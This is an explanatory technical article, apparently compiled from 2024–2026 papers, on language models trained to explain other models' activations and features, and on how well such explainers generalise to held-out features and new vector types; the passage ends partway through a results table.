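# How well trained interpretability explainers generalise to unseen features, layers, models and question types

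## How explainers are trained on the outputs of interpretability tools

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Some interpretability tools for large language models attach a short description to a pattern in the model's internal state. Others alter that state and record how the output changes. Running these tools takes computation and a specialist's time, so since late 2025 several groups have trained language models on the tools' outputs to predict the results for new cases without running the tools. Such a model is called an explainer, and the model whose internals it describes is the target model. The two may start out as copies of the same network.

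An explainer's usefulness depends on how well it handles features nobody has labelled, layers or models absent from its training data, and new kinds of question. Only reproducing its training answers is no use, because the interpretability tool has already supplied them.

### Activations, features and labels

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that recurs throughout this research, has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write the step from layer $\ell-1$ to layer $\ell$ as

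$$\hat h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}, \qquad h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell}) + \hat h^{\ell},$$

where MSA stands for the attention block. Because every layer adds to the vector and none overwrites it, a running sum travels from the bottom of the network to the top at each position. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Its value at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ for an input $x$ is an activation, $h_{\ell,t}(x)$.

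The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own. A common way round this is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce activations. Its encoder expands the activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs in which fewer than 60 entries were nonzero at a time, out of 131,000 in one case. Each entry has its own direction in activation space, called a feature, which is the vector the decoder adds when the entry is active.

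Features come without names. To describe them, Paulo and colleagues ran the target model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. They then gave a larger language model 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, and had it write a short description, called an automatic label. One feature was active on phrases about returning, circling back and retreating, and the larger model described it as words for directional movement, often a return or reversal.

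A feature label inferred from a sample of inputs is a guess, and it describes only the inputs that activate the feature. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching tests what an activation does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with two sentences. Given "Paris is the capital of", a model continues with "France"; given "Rome is the capital of", with "Italy". The experimenter runs the Rome sentence and stores the activation at one layer over the word "Rome". Then she runs the Paris sentence and, at the same layer and position, overwrites the activation with the stored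 one. If the model now answers "Italy", the activation at that place carried the information about which city was meant. If it still answers "France", the swap at that place was not enough. In symbols, let $y$ be the model's output on the Paris sentence and $\tilde y$ its output on the same sentence after the swap. The outcome of the experiment is

$$T_{\text{patch}} = d(y, \tilde y),$$

where $d$ is some measure of the difference between two outputs.

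Input ablation removes part of the input text and leaves the model's internals unchanged. Suppose a multiple-choice question ends with the line "Hint: The answer is B", and the model answers B. The experimenter deletes the hint and runs the model again. If the answer changes to C, the hint caused the model to answer B. The test is useful because a model's written reasoning often doesn't mention such a hint, even when the answer depended on it.

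### Cost and access

The price of automatic labels is a fairly weak reason for wanting a substitute, since estimates for EleutherAI's pipeline vary widely but all come to less than a cent per feature. Paulo and colleagues put the price at 200 dollars per million features. A blog post by EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 costs 1,300 dollars with an open model and 8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly 200,000 for earlier methods.

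Checking the labels costs more. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer, checking 100,000 features costs $588 using their detection method and between $3,600 and $18,700 using the older simulation method. This cost is also falling. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) gives a figure of $58 for detection with a scorer called Jev.

An explainer saves no compute on a single patching question. The experiment takes a few runs of the target model, while an explainer of the same size needs a run for every token of its answer. In Li and colleagues' set-up, it also needs the stored activation from the Rome sentence. Anthropic similarly concedes that sampling an answer from an activation oracle, an explainer that takes free-form questions, takes more compute than producing the activation did.

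An explainer can save work only on questions where the tool would have to search. To label a new direction, the tool searches a corpus for passages where the direction is active, then calls a second model to describe them. The explainer needs only the vector. It can also take a vector that belongs to no dictionary and so has no label to look up. Li and colleagues add that the tools are hard for non-experts to use and often need purpose-built interfaces, while an explainer answers in ordinary language.

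### From tool output to training example

Li and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in November 2025 and in a revised version in February 2026, treat every tool as a function. The tool $T$ takes a target model $\mathcal{M}$ and a question $q$ and returns an explanation $E$. Training gives the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ the question and raises the probability of the tool's answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{E}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(E = T(\mathcal{M}, q)\mid q\big)\right].$$

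The explainer is trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss used for language models. The log-probability of an explanation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the question and the correct tokens before it. The explainer is therefore penalised for a correct description worded differently from the target, and it is trained to reproduce the tool's label even when that label is wrong. It can also lower the loss without using the vector, by relying on any other cue that helps predict the tool's answer.

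The question has to contain a vector, and a prompt is text. In a normal prompt the model looks up each token in an embedding table and starts from the vector it finds there. Li and colleagues put a placeholder into a prompt such as "What does … mean at layer 12?" and skip the look-up at that position. The feature's own vector $v$ goes in as though it were the embedding of a word, and the explainer then runs as usual and writes its answer. If the vectors of explainer and target differ in length, a learned matrix $\Pi_\ell$, one for each layer of the target, converts $v$ first:

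$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(E = T_{\text{feat}}(\mathcal{M}, v, \ell)\mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell\big)\right].$$

The training vectors for this task are SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B, and the answers are the features' labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects such labels. Li and colleagues use six wordings of the question, each asking what the vector encodes or what activates it.

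For patching, the prompt contains the Paris sentence, the token position, the layers and the vector from the Rome run. The explainer must complete one of two fixed sentences, which state either that the most likely output would change to a given word or that it would remain unchanged. Li and colleagues divide the target's layers into four blocks, average the stored activations within a block and overwrite the whole block with that average, because patching one layer at a time changes too few outputs. They also balance the changed and unchanged cases across positions and layers, since otherwise an explainer could score well by always giving the more common answer. Their prompts describe the operation as adding a feature or steering towards it, although the experiment replaces an activation.

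In the ablation task, the explainer gets the multiple-choice question and its hint as plain text, without a vector. It predicts whether the answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what.

These training answers vary in quality. Patching and ablation outcomes are measurements from running the target model, but a feature label is another language model's interpretation of some excerpts and can be wrong.

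### Fine-tuning an explainer, or training an adapter

Researchers first tried to explain activations without training an explainer. In SelfIE, Chen and colleagues have the target model explain its own activations. They insert an activation at a placeholder in a prompt such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message" and let the model generate a response. In most of their experiments, they insert it at the third layer, in place of five copies of the placeholder. They expected this to work because all layers add to the same residual stream, so an early layer may still be able to process an activation from a late one.

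SelfIE works only when the length of the inserted vector falls within a range that is often narrow and differs from vector to vector. Outside that range, the model still writes fluent descriptions, but they are unrelated to the vector, so the failure is hard to spot.

Li and colleagues fine-tune the explainer, either by updating all of its weights or by using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The target model stays fixed, so the explainer's answers are still about the original model. They use copies of the target, close relatives of it and unrelated models as explainers, to test whether a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can explain it.

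Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, leave the language model entirely frozen and train only an adapter, a small map that turns the activation into something the model can describe. Their simplest useful version, the scalar affine adapter, is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

with one number $\alpha$ and one vector $b$ as long as the activation. For Llama-3.1-8B that makes 4,097 trainable numbers. SelfIE is the case where $b$ is zero and the experimenter picks $\alpha$ by hand. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the activation counts. The vector $b$ is the same for every input, and Pepper and colleagues describe it as a default interpretation: with a zero vector as input, the model writes a generic description in the style of the training labels.

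An adapter this small has almost no capacity to memorise labels, because it scales every direction equally. Replacing $\alpha$ with a full matrix, $f(h) = Wh + b$, gives the adapter 16.8 million trainable parameters in the same model and lets it map each direction differently. Pepper and colleagues also test intermediate versions, which add a low-rank matrix to the scalar form.

The loss is again cross-entropy on the label's tokens. Gradients pass back through the frozen model, and only the adapter changes. For a new activation, they scale the vector to unit length, multiply it by a chosen factor, apply $f$ and insert the result at a placeholder in the prompt. The factor still matters after training, so in their main comparisons they generate six descriptions at different scales and select among them by score, using separate random seeds for selection and for the final result. The untrained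 baseline gets the same six attempts. Repeating the selection step requires a scorer as well as an explainer.

Freezing the model has the advantage of keeping the interpreter and subject the same network. Fine-tuning gives the explainer more capacity but also makes shortcuts easier to learn. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) combines the two approaches. It trains an adapter for each target model and layer, then feeds the adapter's output into a single explainer fine-tuned with LoRA.

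### Other sources of training answers

LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, takes its training answers from the text the target model was reading rather than from an interpretability tool. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target some attribute, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and a question with its answer. The explainer receives activations from the conversation but not the prompt, and learns to answer questions, in this case about the assistant's tone.

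Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widen this into a general question-answerer. To the LatentQA data they add yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, for instance whether a review is positive. They also add a task that needs no human labels at all: given activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens, predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after. The mixture has about a million examples, and training on it took 10 hours on an H100 chip's worth of computation for an 8-billion-parameter model. Their oracles do not replace the placeholder's vector as Li and colleagues do. After an early layer they add the activation to it, rescaled to the same length:

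$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

An answer can be true of the text without being true of the activation. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents several details about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might make that inference itself and report it as the target model's.

A natural language autoencoder needs no answers at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor, AR, turns the text back into an activation. Both work to reduce the reconstruction error

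$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. To keep the verbaliser's output readable, both models first train on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude Opus 4.5.

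This objective favours text that helps to rebuild the activation, whether or not its claims are true, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the resulting confabulations, which are fluent but unsupported claims. For example, given a passage about a dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king of that dynasty who does not appear in the passage.

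Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that all supervised explainers can be trained only on questions for which researchers can obtain the right answer. The training data is therefore narrow, and explainers must generalise to everything outside it. This objection applies to explainers trained on tool outputs, which are discussed below and compared with activation oracles and natural language autoencoders.

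### How researchers score the answers

The simplest way to score a feature description is to have a judge rate its similarity to the automatic label. Li and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini to rate each pair from 1 to 5, then convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. For example, "jazz musicians and concerts" and "references to music" should get a 4. They checked the judge against one human annotator, who compared 100 pairs of predictions and made the same choice as the judge in 64. They report 81% agreement, but that figure gives partial credit for near misses. Since the label itself may be wrong, the score measures agreement with the tool and only indirectly measures whether the description is accurate.

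Simulator correlation does not need a label. A simulator model reads the description and a text, then predicts how strongly the vector will be active at each token. The true value is the inner product of the activation with the vector, $a_v(x,\ell,t) = \langle h_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle$. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true values across tokens, averaged over texts. This method works for any vector, including vectors that don't come from a dictionary.

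In detection scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, a model reads a feature's description and a set of excerpts, then decides which excerpts activate the feature. Researchers report the result as accuracy or as F1, which combines the share of flagged excerpts that activate the feature with the share of activating excerpts that the model flagged. Detection is more lenient than simulation because the model doesn't have to identify the token responsible. Paulo and colleagues found that the two methods agree with human ratings of explanations about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation.

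In generation scoring, a model writes new texts to fit a feature's description, and the experimenter runs the target model on them to see whether the feature activates. Pepper and colleagues report a hit rate, the share of texts that activate the feature at all, and coverage, the share of features activated by at least one text.

Detection and generation scoring can give different results for the same description. Suppose a feature is active on the names of all cities and the explainer describes it as "European capitals". Every text written to that description will activate the feature, so the description gets a perfect generation score, but its detection score is lower because it doesn't cover excerpts about Tokyo. If the description is too broad, such as "names of places" for a feature active only on Paris, a model can use it to identify every active excerpt, but many of the new texts a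 model writes from it won't activate the feature.

Patching and ablation have definite outcomes, so an explainer's predictions of them can be scored without a judge. Li and colleagues report three metrics. Has-changed F1 measures how well the explainer predicts whether the output changes, averaged over the changed and unchanged classes. Content match measures whether it predicts what the output becomes, and exact match requires both predictions to be right. For vectors that stand for a known topic, Pepper and colleagues compare the explainer's description with an entry for every topic in the collection. They report recall@k, which is how often the right topic is among the k closest entries.

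## New features from the same dictionary

The easiest test of an explainer is to train it on a random subset of the features in one SAE dictionary and have it describe the rest. The held-out vectors are new, but they come from the same SAE and model as the training vectors, and the same labeller described them in the same style. An explainer that fails this test is unlikely to pass harder ones. Passing also has some practical value, because a laboratory could then label part of a large dictionary and use the explainer for the rest.

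### Memorising, interpolating and reading the vector

Suppose the training set contains features for France, Germany and Spain, and the held-out feature is active on mentions of Portugal. An explainer that has only memorised its training pairs can only guess at the new feature's meaning. One that interpolates answers with the label of a training feature that points in a similar direction, perhaps "Spain", or with a blend of several such labels, perhaps "European countries". One that has learned a general map from directions to meanings can answer "Portugal" even if no training feature points in a similar direction.

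Scores on held-out features rule out pure memorising, but interpolation can earn a good score as well. Li and colleagues therefore compare their explainer with a nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the label of the most similar training feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{NN}}(v) = D\Big(\arg\max_{v_i \in S_{\mathrm{train}}} \langle v_i, v\rangle\Big).$$

Here $S_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the set of training features and $D$ maps a feature to its label. If all the vectors have the same length, the largest inner product belongs to the feature at the smallest angle to $v$.

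The baseline can do well only where the dictionary contains groups of related directions. *C²R* (2026), a paper on removing redundant SAE features, notes that distinct features tend to be nearly orthogonal. An isolated feature is therefore about equally far from all the others, and its nearest neighbour's label may be unrelated to it.

### The test on Llama-3.1-8B

Li and colleagues held out 50 features from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B except layer 3, for which Neuronpedia had no features. This gave them 1,550 test features across 31 layers. They also ran a smaller version on Gemma-2-9B, without the simulator. Scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

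| Method | Llama: judged similarity to the label | Llama: simulator score | Gemma: judged similarity to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer, base model | 76.2 | 45.1 | 43.5 |
| Trained explainer, instruction-tuned model | 77.1 | 42.7 | 57.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 32.4 |
| SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 24.1 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | not measured |

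On Llama, the trained explainer's average judged similarity is close to 75, the score for a description the judge rates "related and fairly similar" to the label. It scores 17.7 points higher than the nearest neighbour on judged similarity and 11.4 higher on the simulator score, so it does more than copy the closest training label. A method that combined the labels of several neighbours might close some of that gap, and a comparison with a single neighbour cannot rule out that the explainer works this way.

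The nearest neighbour scores higher than SelfIE, which uses an untrained model, on similarity to the correct label, but lower on the simulator score. This is probably because the nearest neighbour always answers with a real Neuronpedia label, so its wording resembles the correct label even when its content is wrong. The simulator score depends instead on how well the description predicts where the feature is active. The simulator was trained on Neuronpedia labels, which if anything should have favoured the nearest neighbour. The trained explainer scores highest on both measures, even though SelfIE had five attempts per feature.

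Every method scores lower on Gemma than on Llama, though the ranking of the methods is the same. The two untrained methods drop too, so part of the decline probably comes from the dictionary or its labels rather than the explainer. The base model still beats the nearest neighbour by 11 points, but its score of 43.5 lies between "mostly unrelated" and "somewhat related" on the judge's scale. Instruction tuning adds almost 14 points on Gemma but hardly changes the judged score on Llama. Li and colleagues attribute the Gemma gain to abilities that the model acquired in instruction tuning, which is plausible but untested.

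### How an explainer can beat its own labels

The base Llama explainer's simulator score is 1.8 points above that of the Neuronpedia labels, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The instruction-tuned version scores just below the labels. Overall, these explainers match the labels but don't clearly beat them. Even matching them needs explaining, because the explainers were trained on Neuronpedia labels.

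The labels contain errors, and an explainer that learns a general map does not have to reproduce them. Neuronpedia's pipeline writes a label once, from a handful of excerpts. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on an automated agent that proposes and tests explanations, notes that such single-pass methods often don't check the label against the feature, and that they handle features with several distinct triggers badly. With the cross-entropy loss, the best possible explainer assigns each label the probability that the labeller would write it for that vector:

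$$p_{\mathcal{E}}(E \mid v) = P\big(T_{\mathrm{feat}}(\mathcal{M}, v, \ell) = E \mid v\big).$$

If the labeller describes a certain kind of feature correctly 60% of the time and makes a different mistake each of the other times, the correct description is the most probable one. An explainer trained on these labels that answers with its most probable description is therefore right more often than the labeller. Pepper and colleagues compare this to a regression line, which can lie closer to the truth than the noisy points it was fitted to.

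An explainer can correct random mistakes in its training labels only if it pools evidence from many features, since each feature has just one label. An explainer that memorises its training labels will repeat their mistakes. Pooling doesn't correct mistakes that the labeller makes consistently. If the labeller describes most code features vaguely, the explainer will probably do the same.

Li and colleagues manually checked for label errors in 100 cases where the judge had given their explainer a score of zero. They attributed 43.5% of these cases to wrong or ambiguous Neuronpedia labels and 11% to errors by the judge. In one case, the feature was active on phrases like "rather than", but its label described technical terms about computational processes. The explainer scored zero for correctly describing the feature as phrases that indicate comparison or contrast.

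They count 27% of the failures as plain explainer errors and put another 18% in a separate group, where the feature is active on fewer than 0.001% of tokens and is hard for anyone to describe. The explainer's descriptions of those features were also wrong, so its share of the failures is better put at 45%. The analysis covers only low scores. An explainer that reproduces a wrong label gets a high score from the judge, and nobody checked how often that happened. The judged similarity of 76.2 could therefore understate or overstate the explainer's accuracy.

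Pepper and colleagues use generation scoring, which measures how often texts written to match a description activate the feature, and so avoids comparison with the labels. Their best example is feature 41101 of an SAE that Goodfire trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", is so general that only 2% of the texts written to match it activated the feature. Untrained SelfIE gave three unrelated descriptions at three scales, including a small hill and a formal meeting. These scored between 0 and 17%. The trained adapter described event listeners and callback functions at all three scales and scored 98 to 100%.

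Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this example. They found similar cases in 30 of 4,541 held-out Goodfire features (0.7%) and 87 of 3,243 from Llama Scope (2.7%), the SAE collection that Li and colleagues used. For these features, no version of the label produced any activating text, while at least one of the adapter's descriptions succeeded in all ten attempts. Cases this extreme are rare, so the averages must come from more ordinary differences.

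### The best of six candidates

The largest reported lead over the labels is on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on features from the model's layer 50, and the best adapter had a hit rate of 69.7% on held-out features, compared with 50.0% for the labels.

The adapter's figure is for the best of its six descriptions of each feature. The maximum of six noisy scores is too high on average, even if all six descriptions are equally good. If a description with a true hit rate of 50% is scored six times on ten texts each, the best score will average about 70%, which would be enough to produce the whole reported gap.

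Pepper and colleagues score the chosen description again with a separate random seed and report only the second score, so the published figures do not have this flaw. They gave the labels six attempts under the same procedure, and the result for a label repeated six times stayed at 50.0%.

Even after rescoring, six descriptions have an advantage over six copies of one label because they offer different options to choose from. Pepper and colleagues therefore added a baseline that chooses among the original label and five paraphrases of it. The table gives the hit rate for each dictionary, using the best adapter trained on that dictionary.

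| Target model and dictionary | Trained adapter | Label and five paraphrases | Label repeated six times | Untrained SelfIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama Scope | 46.1% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Goodfire | 59.2% | 56.1% | 50.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Goodfire | 69.7% | 60.4% | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, Gemma Scope | 38.9% | 39.1% | 32.6% | 28.5% |

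On the 70B model, rewording the label and choosing the best version adds 10.4 points, about half of the adapter's lead, without any new information about the feature. The other 9.3 points are a fairer estimate of what the adapter contributes. The adapter's lead over the paraphrases is 3 to 5 points on the smaller Llama model, and it has no lead on Gemma.

Even the paraphrases may be too weak a baseline, because a paraphrase of a wrong label is still wrong, whereas the adapter's candidates can differ in content. Running the labeller six times on different excerpts would let its labels differ in content too, and would show whether the adapter produces any information that the labeller could not have found in the same number of attempts.

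The scalar affine adapter also scored higher on detection at 70B, with an F1 of 0.760 against 0.701 for the paraphrases. On Llama Scope's 8B features, the best adapter only tied with the original labels, at 0.722. But Pepper and colleagues choose the best description separately for each measure, so a single description may not do well on both. For one feature of the 70B model, "Technical explanations of how software systems work" had a detection F1 of 0.80 and a hit rate of zero, while a description about embedded and operating systems had an F1 of zero and a hit rate of 100%. This is one of the most extreme disagreements among 1,000 features, but anyone who wants one label per feature has to decide which kind of error matters more.

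Even with six attempts per feature, about one in six of the 70B model's held-out features never received a description that activated them (83.2% received at least one).

### Stronger labels and feedback from the target

The usual labels are a weak baseline, because stronger models write more accurate ones. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, with labels by stronger models for the same features. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, generative accuracy, a measure similar to the hit rate, was 21.0% for the default labels and 40.0% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 33.9% and 55.7%. These gains of 19 and 22 points are about as large as the 70B adapter's lead over its training labels, and much larger than the leads of the adapters for the smaller models, though the two papers' measures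 are not identical.

He and colleagues also tested what an explainer gains from learning by results as well as by imitation. They first fine-tuned an explainer on the default labels. For features outside that training set, the explainer then wrote several candidate descriptions each. Another language model wrote texts to fit each candidate $e$, and the target model processed them. The candidate's score is the highest activation of the feature on any of its texts,

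$$s(e) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}(e)} a_t,$$

where $\mathcal{T}(e)$ is the set of texts and $a_t$ the feature's activation on text $t$. The candidate with the highest score became the preferred answer. The rejected answer was normally the best of those that fell short of it by a set margin, so that it sounded plausible but did not work as well. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, did the rest. He and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the improved explainer.

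The explainer did worst on every measure after the first of its three training stages, which used only labels. The first round of feedback added 20 points to its score for capturing the inputs that activate a feature. After both rounds, its generative accuracy was higher than that of labels written by Claude and GPT-5 in all six combinations of model and layer. Its training gave it an edge on this measure, because the reward and the test both depend on writing texts that activate the feature. The stronger labels still captured the activating inputs better at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, by 86.3% to 84.3%.

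Feedback addresses the consistent errors that pooling cannot remove. One Gemma feature had a default label about web development, but a text written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all. The trained explainer's description named the Dart programming language and its core library, and a text written to fit that description activated the feature more strongly than any text in Neuronpedia's records. However, feedback requires running the target model for every training feature, which is part of the computation that explainers are supposed to save.

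### Memorisation in larger adapters

Pepper and colleagues trained adapters with between one and 16.8 million trainable parameters, and comparing them shows memorisation directly. They trained every adapter on Llama Scope features from layer 19. The losses below are for held-out features.

| Adapter | Trainable numbers | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scale only | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scalar affine | 4,097 | 1.787 |
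| Scalar affine with low-rank terms (rank 64) | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Full-rank affine | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

The full-rank adapter's loss on its own training features was 0.64. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the adapter gave correct label tokens a geometric mean probability of about 53% on those features and about 17% on held-out features. The scalar affine adapter's loss was practically the same on held-out features as on its training features.

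Pepper and colleagues think the full-rank adapter behaves almost like a lookup table. SAE features spread over nearly all 4,096 dimensions of the activation space, so a full matrix can treat many of them separately and fit each one's label, including any mistakes in it. To test whether the adapter overfitted because each feature had only one label, they added five paraphrases of each label. It still overfitted, and its validation loss began to rise about a third of the way through the first pass over the data.

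Stopping early would not have put the full-rank adapter ahead of the one with low-rank terms. After one pass, its validation loss was already higher, at 1.691 against 1.661, and the adapter with low-rank terms kept improving until the third pass. Yet the full-rank adapter ended slightly ahead of the scalar affine one. It had memorised much of its training set but still learned something that carried over to new features. A large gap between training and validation loss is therefore a reason to distrust the training score, but it does not prove that the explainer is useless on new features.

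The best adapter capacity depends on the dictionary. On a Gemma SAE with 16,000 features, the plain scalar affine adapter had the lowest loss, and adding low-rank terms raised the loss more as their rank increased. On a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features, the low-rank terms helped again.

A lower loss does not guarantee better descriptions either. On Goodfire features, the scalar affine adapter had a hit rate of 59.2%, compared with 55.2% for the version with low-rank terms. The loss rewards close imitation of the labels, so the low-rank terms may partly learn the labeller's habits. Much of the scalar affine adapter's improvement in loss comes from its bias vector, which is the same for every feature.

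Fine-tuning the language model gives an explainer far more capacity than any of these adapters, and it did not hurt performance in this test. Pepper and colleagues fine-tuned a LoRA explainer on the same Goodfire features and got a hit rate of 62.3%. Li and colleagues got nearly the same judged similarity from LoRA (76.0) as from updating all the weights (76.2).

### Near-duplicates and shared labels

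A random split keeps the same vector from appearing in both the training and test sets, but it leaves very similar vectors in both. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that if an SAE has more features than the layer has concepts, several features may represent the same concept. Such features can have almost identical decoder directions. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measures likely duplication as the share of features whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeds a chosen threshold, and *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets that threshold at 0.9. In its experiments, one change to the SAE's training more than halved this share in some settings, so the amount of duplication varies between dictionaries.

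Suppose a group of $k$ near-duplicates exists and the experimenter holds out a fraction $p$ of all features at random. For a held-out member of the group, the chance that at least one of its duplicates remains in the training set is about

$$1 - p^{\,k-1}.$$

If a tenth of the features are held out, roughly the share in the Goodfire experiments, there is a 90% chance that a held-out feature's only duplicate is in the training set. If it has two duplicates, the chance that at least one is there rises to 99%. Li and colleagues held out only 50 of each layer's 131,000 features, so any duplicate of a held-out feature was almost certainly available for training. They also trained on all layers together, so the training data could include the same concept from a neighbouring layer. Pepper and colleagues' comparison of adapters has a similar weakness because it combines two dictionaries of different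 sizes from the same layer, which probably share many concepts.

Duplicates in the training set cannot alone account for the explainer's 17.7-point lead over the nearest-neighbour baseline, because they help the baseline at least as much. But they can raise both scores, in which case the explainer's 76.2 overstates how well it does on features without close relatives in the training set. Splitting the scores by each held-out feature's similarity to its nearest training feature would show the size of this effect, which the overall average does not.

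Shared labels leak differently, because the features that share them need not be similar. The generic label of feature 41101 belongs to 51 Goodfire features, and a random split would leave most of them in the training set. An explainer can learn to give this label to anything that looks like code, and its answer will match the held-out label exactly. He et al. measured how often features that point in different directions receive similar descriptions, using 2,000 held-out features of Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.66% for Claude's labels and 3.74% for their own explainer's descriptions.

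Vague labels of this kind inflate judged similarity but not the hit rate, because few of the texts written from them activate the feature. For feature 41101, the adapter did not reproduce the shared label but generated a specific description that worked. Label leakage would have led it to repeat the shared label.

The best evidence against leakage as the main explanation comes from testing an adapter on a different dictionary. Pepper and colleagues trained a scalar affine adapter on Goodfire features and tested it on Llama Scope features, whose labels were not in its training data. Its hit rate was 47.6%, compared with 46.1% for the same kind of adapter trained on Llama Scope. The two dictionaries may contain similar directions, but an adapter with 4,097 parameters is too small to store tens of thousands of them.

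A random sample also under-represents the features that matter most. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated, the ten most frequently active features account for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contribute most are also harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. Only about one in 260 random samples of 50 features from a dictionary of 131,000 would include one of a layer's top ten. Held-out scores therefore measure how well an explainer performs on typical features, most of which are rarely active.

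## New kinds of vector: whole activations, differences and topic directions

Researchers also want to explain vectors that no SAE produced, such as the activation at one token, the difference between two activations, or an average over many inputs that represents a topic. These vectors differ systematically from the training data of an explainer trained on SAE features, so applying the explainer to them involves a distribution shift.

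### Why mixtures are harder to describe

An SAE feature has roughly one meaning, while an activation combines many features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, reports an average of fewer than 300 active features per token. Together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An activation can therefore be written as

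$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i d_i + r,$$

where $d_i$ are the directions of the $k$ active features, $a_i$ their strengths and $r$ the part that the SAE misses.

If the active features are equally strong and at right angles to each other, and $r$ is zero, the cosine of the angle between the activation and each of them is $1/\sqrt{k}$. With one active feature, the activation points exactly along it. With four, the angle to each is 60 degrees, and with 300 it is almost 87 degrees (a cosine of 0.058), so the activation is nearly perpendicular to every feature it contains. In 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 131,000 random directions would by chance have a cosine of about 0.07 with the activation, so some inactive features would lie closer to it than the active ones do.

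Real activations are less extreme, because some features are much stronger than others. But a one-line description can still cover only a few of those features, and when an explainer is trained on SAE features, the right answer is always one short description.

Subtracting one activation from another cancels whatever the two have in common. If the activation for "Rome is the capital of" is subtracted from the one for "Paris is the capital of", most of what remains concerns the two cities, and the Rome features have a negative sign. A full description would therefore have to cover both what the vector points towards and what it points away from, while feature labels cover only the first.

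### From features to activations and differences

Li and colleagues tested their feature-trained Llama explainers on both kinds of vector. They took whole activations from web text and differences from CounterFact, a dataset of factual sentences like the two about Paris and Rome. These vectors have no reference labels, so the only measure is the simulator score, again multiplied by 100.

| Method | SAE features | Whole activations | Differences |
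|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer, all weights | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Trained explainer, LoRA | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five scales | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

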